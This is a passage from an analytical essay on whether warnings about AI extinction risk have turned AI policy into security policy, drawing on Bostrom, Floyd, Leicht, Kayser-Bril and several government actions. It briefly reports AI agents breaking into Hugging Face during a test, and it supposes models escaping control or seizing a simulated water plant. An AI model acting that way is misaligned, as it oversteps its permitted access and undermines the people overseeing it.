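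Bostrom concludes that a general defence against easily made weapons of this kind would need real-time worldwide surveillance. As an illustration, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" monitored by "freedom officers". In a passage quoted in a discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, he calls the protection that surveillance and global governance would give "a considerable reason in favor" of them. But he also discusses their dangers. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

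Hobson and Corry are right about the direction of the argument, but their summary leaves out the narrower measures Bostrom suggests against particular dangers, such as background checks in some laboratories and having a small number of monitored companies make DNA to order. He turns to universal surveillance when the danger could be any invention, made by anyone. A writer who names one dangerous capability can ask for a remedy limited to that capability. Warning that AI in general could end humanity gives officials no obvious limit on how far their measures should go.

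Some scholars think national and human survival are more closely linked than this debate suggests. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that for nuclear weapons the two are often intertwined, because a nation does not survive the collapse of civilisation. Leaders who accept this can protect humanity for selfish reasons. The argument is weaker for AI as long as some leaders believe the winner of an AI race would be safe.

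An appeal to humanity fails if a government quotes it to justify its own crash programme. It also fails, in the way Hobson and Corry fear, if an international body gains the power to inspect and use force while most of the people it claims to protect have no say in how it uses that power.

### Asking for emergency measures within moral limits

Some people believe that the danger from AI is so great that ordinary politics cannot deal with it. They need a way to decide whether asking for emergency measures is right. Rita Floyd offers one in her book *The Morality of Security*, which Floyd, Loader and colleagues debate in a symposium. She adapts the tradition of just war theory, which has tried for centuries to limit when and how states fight. Her theory of just securitization allows someone to begin securitizing an issue only under five conditions:

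1. There is an objective threat, probable enough to matter, to the survival or essential character of people, a political or social order, an ecosystem or a species.
2. The thing to be protected deserves protection. Human beings always do. A state does only if it meets its people's basic needs and respects those of outsiders.
3. The speaker sincerely intends to protect it.
4. The expected good is greater than the expected harm.
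5. Emergency measures have a reasonable chance of success, and a better chance than less harmful alternatives.

Further conditions apply once the measures begin. Officials must aim the measures only at the threat that justified them, cause as little harm as possible and respect certain human rights. They must end the measures when the threat has gone, preferably with a public announcement, and try to prevent a relapse. Anyone who meets the five conditions may securitize, but Floyd thinks doing so becomes a duty only after ordinary politics has failed.

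Humanity easily meets Floyd's condition that whatever is being protected must deserve protection, but her condition that the threat be real is much harder to establish for AI. Researchers can measure what existing systems do, but claims about extinction concern systems that do not yet exist, and experts disagree widely about how likely those systems are to escape control. Floyd asks for a "sufficiently high probability", which leaves open whether a 5% chance of extinction would be enough. Even a sincere, well-argued warning would not meet her standard if the threat turned out not to be real.

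It would also be hard to show that emergency measures would work better than ordinary rules. Governments have little experience with strict regulation of advanced AI, so nobody has a good baseline for comparison. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would have to pass the proportionality test, and its expected harm could include nuclear war. Sincerity is hard to judge when a warning comes from a company that would profit from rules that keep out competitors. Since people cannot forget how to build a dangerous system, it is unclear when officials could declare the threat over.

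The criminologist Ian Loader points out a practical problem with Floyd's theory. Officials often deny that they are securitizing anything, so they can reject her tests as irrelevant. They also tend to act when they are excited and anxious, which makes it hard to work through a list of moral conditions. Floyd accepts that there may be no real securitization that meets all her conditions. Her theory may therefore be most useful to critics and the public, who can ask which condition a proposal fails to meet. Open securitization has gone wrong when measures outlast the danger, or when officials start using them against something else.

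### Examining one's own position

Writers can also ask how their job, funding and background affect what they see as a danger. Belfield recalls Sears doing this in a 2020 conversation, after Sears had read an article on race and visions of the apocalypse. Sears noticed that the authors he cited were "mostly white Anglo men like myself", and asked who defines humanity and for what ends. He thought his own work had hidden differences between people to create a single humanity, and that communities elsewhere might fear other dangers and prefer other remedies. Hobson and Corry made much the same criticism three years later.

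People who warn about AI have further reasons to ask such questions. Hobson and Corry note that research centres on existential risk have received large sums from wealthy individuals and attracted policymakers' attention. An employee of an AI company, an academic with a philanthropic grant and an official in an intelligence agency may describe the same test result differently, and Bigo's work suggests that readers will believe them partly because of the posts they hold.

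Writers can reflect on their own interests with little effort, but doing so doesn't show whether the danger is real. Opponents can also use an honest account of those interests to dismiss an accurate warning. The reflection has failed if the writer adds a paragraph about funding but changes none of the claims or demands. It has helped somewhat if, for example, the writer asks people in poorer countries what they want from an AI treaty and then changes the proposal.

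### One warning written three ways

Suppose that researchers have made an alarming discovery and that an adviser drafts this invented warning about it:

> An AI model has taken control of a simulated water-treatment plant without human help. A rival government will soon have such models. Our nation's survival depends on building better ones first.

A version that uses risk framing could read:

> An AI model has taken control of a simulated water-treatment plant without human help. Many real plants have the same weaknesses. The water regulator should require operators to fix them, and developers should test for this ability before they release a model. Parliament should review both rules in two years.

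The warning no longer mentions a rival, and the danger now lies in conditions that engineers can change. Responsibility moves from a defence ministry to a water regulator. The warning is also somewhat less urgent, so a busy minister may put the repairs off until next year.

A version that speaks for humanity would ask for much more:

> An AI model has taken control of a simulated water-treatment plant without human help. More capable models could disable the systems that keep people alive in every country. All governments should halt the training of such models until an international body, in which poorer countries have an equal vote, agrees it is safe to continue.

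Here the rival government is now a necessary partner. The equal vote is a partial answer to Hobson and Corry, but the body would still have power over every country's research. The adviser has also moved from one test on a simulated plant to a claim about human survival, which needs much more evidence.

An open request for emergency measures, written with Floyd's conditions in mind, could read:

> An AI model has taken control of a simulated water-treatment plant without human help. Three independent teams think criminals will probably use it within months to poison the water of millions of people, and repairs will take a year. The government should suspend public access to the model now. A court should review the order every month, and the government should lift it when the repairs are complete.

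In this version, the adviser asks for an exceptional power, but a narrow and temporary one that a judge oversees. The adviser also commits to a probability and a time period, so later events can show that the warning was wrong. The risk version makes no such prediction, and its author could go on recommending precautions for decades.

All the versions open with the same sentence about the test, and an official who wants to use the model as a weapon may repeat only that sentence.

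## Judging whether warnings have turned AI policy into security policy

Critics say that warnings about AI have already changed policy, but they disagree about how. Some say security officials are taking over a civilian technology, while others say politicians are being too lenient with the industry. Evidence for one charge may count against the other.

### What the critics say

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (2025), Leicht argued that people who predict securitisation help to bring it about. He was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed that great powers deter one another from building destabilising AI by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, whose centre had published the 2023 extinction statement, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had just won a defence contract.

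Leicht thinks several groups gain from such predictions. Leading AI companies can use close ties with government to keep out newcomers, and defence firms can win contracts. Safety advocates may hope that Republicans who would never regulate a commercial product will accept controls on a strategic one. Other people then adapt their proposals to the shift they expect, which helps cause it.

Leicht uses "securitisation" more loosely than the Copenhagen School. He applies it to any shift of decisions about AI from civilian and commercial circles to national security officials, even without an emergency. Yet he found little of this in the United States when he wrote. Military contracts for AI were a tiny part of the defence budget, and President Trump had presented Stargate, a $500 billion private computing project, mainly in civilian terms. The extinction statement was almost two years old by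 then, so it had not quickly put national security officials in charge of AI.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, discuss risk thresholds, the levels of danger above which somebody has to act. They cite Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped to found nuclear risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that experts in a democracy should measure risks and the public's representatives should decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations now make that decision themselves, and that they use a supposed race with China and speculative talk of extinction to hurry AI into military use under weaker standards.

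The nuclear history also complicates Khlaaf and Myers West's argument, because if American engineers kept strict thresholds during the Cold War, a sense of national danger does not lower standards by itself. They treat the race and extinction as parts of one pretext, although someone who fears extinction has a reason to demand more testing. The best evidence for their charge would be a case in which a defence official accepted a less reliable system because of a warning about extinction.

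Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which reports on automated decision-making, makes nearly the opposite complaint to Leicht's in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. Tobacco companies fought regulation by asking for more research into present harm, he writes, whereas AI executives draw attention to future catastrophe. He argues that this makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built. His main example is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who repeated the extinction statement's warning in a September 2023 speech and seconds later praised voluntary rules designed by American companies. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

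Leicht therefore expects talk of danger to bring more state control, and Kayser-Bril thinks it has brought less. Both could be right about different countries or different kinds of talk. But if a critic blames the warnings for both heavy intervention and light regulation, no policy could refute the critic's theory.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, and almost no discussion of the chips, money and politics AI depends on. These findings are evidence about the quality of the academic argument. They rely on examples in their introduction to show its influence on policy, including von der Leyen's speech and Yoshua Bengio's appointment to chair a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They also cite SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests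 for advanced models, and the ties between technology investors and the Trump administration.

The speech and the appointment do show that the warnings, and a scientist who gave them, reached European officials. SB 1047 is weaker evidence because California's governor vetoed it. The investor Marc Andreessen is a poor example of the influence of existential-risk thinking. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, his firm paid for a website opposing SB 1047, and he has written that the greatest risk of AI is Chinese dominance.

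### What would establish the charge

To show that a warning caused a security measure, a critic has to establish that the warning came first and find evidence linking the two. For example, an official might have cited the warning, or the person who gave it might have helped draft the policy. The critic also has to show that commercial and military rivalry would not have produced the same measure anyway.

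The timing only partly fits the claim that warnings turned AI policy into security policy. *Big bang, low bar* notes that existential risk from AI came up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. But American fear of losing an AI race is older. Transformer dates it to 2017, when China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American companies would help Chinese ones. The National Security Commission's report, which mentioned China many times, came out in 2021. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, seven months before the extinction statement.

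Those chip controls are nevertheless one of the better examples of concern about advanced AI leading to a security measure. Transformer cites reporting by *WIRED* that traces the controls to a few officials and researchers. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked at the National Security Commission. Transformer attributes the policy partly to some officials' belief that irreversible dominance would go to the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at every kind of mental task. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the research organisations that appear to have shaped the administration's thinking. Transformer discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also its main funder.

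This influence came through jobs and grants more than through public statements, much as Bigo's work on security professionals would suggest. But it is not evidence that fear of extinction produced the controls, because an official who thought AI would be powerful had enough reason to keep the best chips from a rival, even without worrying about losing control of AI.

Rivalry is hard to treat as a separate cause because people partly create it by talking about it. According to a *New Yorker* report recounted in Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Transformer also argues that Chinese planners mainly want to spread useful AI through the economy, and that their most comprehensive strategy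 does not mention AGI. If so, American officials have been responding partly to other people's descriptions of China.

Such descriptions can affect China too. The American government's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. The researcher Samm Sacks reported that when it came out, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is only one person's remark, but it describes the mechanism that Leicht fears. However, the remark is about talk of a race, and many who promoted that talk wanted contracts or less regulation.

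### The turn to national security

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. The commission, which advises Congress, wanted long contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and wanted the defence secretary to give the project a priority rating normally associated with urgent military supplies. It justified its interest in emerging technology by arguing that whichever country led in it would tip the balance of power.

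The extinction statement and Aschenbrenner's essay, which was published five months earlier, both came early enough to have had some influence, but it is harder to trace how they might have done so. In an interview with Axios (2025), the commissioner Michael Kuiken said that he had put the idea to his colleagues and that they should assume China could surprise them at any time. When the interviewer raised the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken replied that most people would rather the American government had it than the Chinese. He added that there were "definitely risks along the way".

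Kuiken had evidently heard the warning, but he answered it with an argument about rivalry. His reply does not show that he learned of AI's power from people warning about extinction, since companies hoping to build AGI had advertised that power for years. The recommendation was a securitizing move addressed to Congress. In February 2025 the commissioners were still circulating it among lawmakers and officials.

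The British government went further in the same month by renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said the institute's work "won't change". But in the same announcement, the government gave the institute a new criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

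Of the security decisions considered here, this one has the clearest link to a scientific warning. In a written statement ten days later, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), Kyle cited the *International AI Safety Report* led by Bengio. He said that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and that the country must not ignore this.

Even so, Kyle gave national security and protection from crime as his reasons for the new name, and turned to Bengio's report only near the end. He also called on democracies to maintain their leadership in AI. The warning helped justify the institute's work, but it may have had little to do with the renaming. The AI Now Institute (2025), where Khlaaf and Myers West work, saw the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of advanced AI. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair,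 said it had focused on security from the start.

The British case resembles Huysmans' Home Office example. Kyle placed AI safety alongside chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and connected it to defence and police work. But he announced no emergency powers, so this was not securitization in the Copenhagen School's sense.

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese AI models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). In the foreword, they point to the history of Huawei and ZTE, Chinese companies whose telecoms equipment American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Removing that equipment later cost billions of dollars, and the chairmen fear that Chinese models will become equally hard to remove.

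The House Intelligence Committee had warned about Huawei and ZTE in 2012, more than a decade before the extinction statement, so the chairmen's argument has an obvious source outside the debate about AI catastrophe. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the chairmen drew their findings from hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories. Their report has a classified annex, so outside experts cannot check all the evidence. Leicht had named this as a drawback of securitization, because a government can dismiss its critics by saying they have not seen the secret material.

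### Investigations, a lawsuit and talks with China

Other American officials used ordinary law in 2026. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, October 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). In November, California sued OpenAI after the company's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, November 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

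Neither action depends on a claim about national or human survival. The commission is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices, and California is asking a court to judge something that has already happened. Earlier warnings may have made the break-in seem foreseeable, which would help the state's case. If so, they would have strengthened ordinary regulation, contrary to what Leicht and Kayser-Bril each fear.

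The American and Chinese governments also began to treat AI as a shared danger. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios (September 2026) in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". The Chinese account called for AI to remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

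That phrase is close to the language of the scientists' warnings, but similar wording is weak evidence of influence. Governments have their own reasons to want control of a powerful technology, and Trump gave no details of the guardrails. If Sears was right, rivalry may also keep such talks from achieving much.

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, has described the danger of AI in both national and shared terms. Transformer quotes him as saying that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. After Shenzhen he said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, noted that this agreement appeared in no written statement. One official can evidently hold both views at once, so it is risky to classify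 a whole government by a single speech.

### What experiments show about audiences

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on how warnings affect ordinary readers. The experiments ran in 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risk, present harms or benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

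The headlines about existential risk strengthened readers' belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, readers of these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop. In the experiment that measured all three kinds of rating, participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

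This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people forget about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about Kayser-Bril's charge, which concerns politicians. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A survey of readers cannot explain choices like the British government's decision to keep bias outside its institute's remit. The reported results also did not test securitization, which would require asking whether readers became more willing to accept secrecy, emergency powers or a race with China.

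An older American experiment, reported in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, came closer. Participants read one of three short articles. A nationalist one urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China, another quoted Elon Musk warning that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, and the third quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all humanity. The Musk article reduced agreement with more spending on military AI by 27%, while the other two had little effect.

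Every participant in the experiment, including those who received no article, first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore compares different responses to a race and cannot measure the effect of announcing one. It does suggest that a warning about the dangers of a race need not make the public more warlike. Among participants who wanted cooperation with China, 29% also wanted more military investment and so saw no conflict between the two policies.

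More recent surveys are similarly mixed. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that public opinion broadly matches the White House's view of a competitive race. But in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most voters who had to choose preferred stricter rules, even if China might take the lead. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that people respond more to nearer harms such as losing their jobs. If the warnings have helped securitize AI, it was probably by persuading officials and their advisers, whom none of these studies tested.

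### How the outcome differs between governments

Officials who accept the same warning may act on it differently. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official AI policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. They recorded which terms appeared together within a moving window of 15 words, then calculated which ones appeared near "safety" more often than chance would predict. A score of 1 means that two terms always appeared together, and a score of 0 means that they appeared together no more often than by chance.

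In the European texts, the term most closely tied to "safety" was "health", with a score of 0.517. The most influential terms in the wider network included "conformity assessment", the procedure for checking that a product meets legal requirements. Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify. In the American texts, "safety" was closest to "robustness" (0.383), and the network centred on fields such as education, employment and finance. Guo and Zhang interpret this as managing the risks of a technical system sector by sector. In the Chinese texts, "safety" was closest to "stability" (0.242), and the network centred on generated content and its labelling, which they connect with maintaining social order.

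The American result is fragile. Guo and Zhang count 15 windows for both "robustness" and "reliability", the two terms closest to safety. A word that occurs once in a text falls into 15 successive windows, so each score seems to depend on a single mention. "Health", by contrast, appears in 975 windows of the European texts. The American collection also includes President Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, so the collection is a doubtful guide to later policy. Guo and Zhang caution that official texts may differ from what agencies do.

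They also assume that all three governments have securitized AI, and then ask what followed. But certifying a product or assessing the risks of hiring software is ordinary regulation, and finding it in a policy text could just as well mean that securitization never happened. Their comparison is more useful for showing why policy shouldn't be judged by its vocabulary. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese official could not copy the British institute's change of name from "Safety" to "Security" by swapping one word for another.
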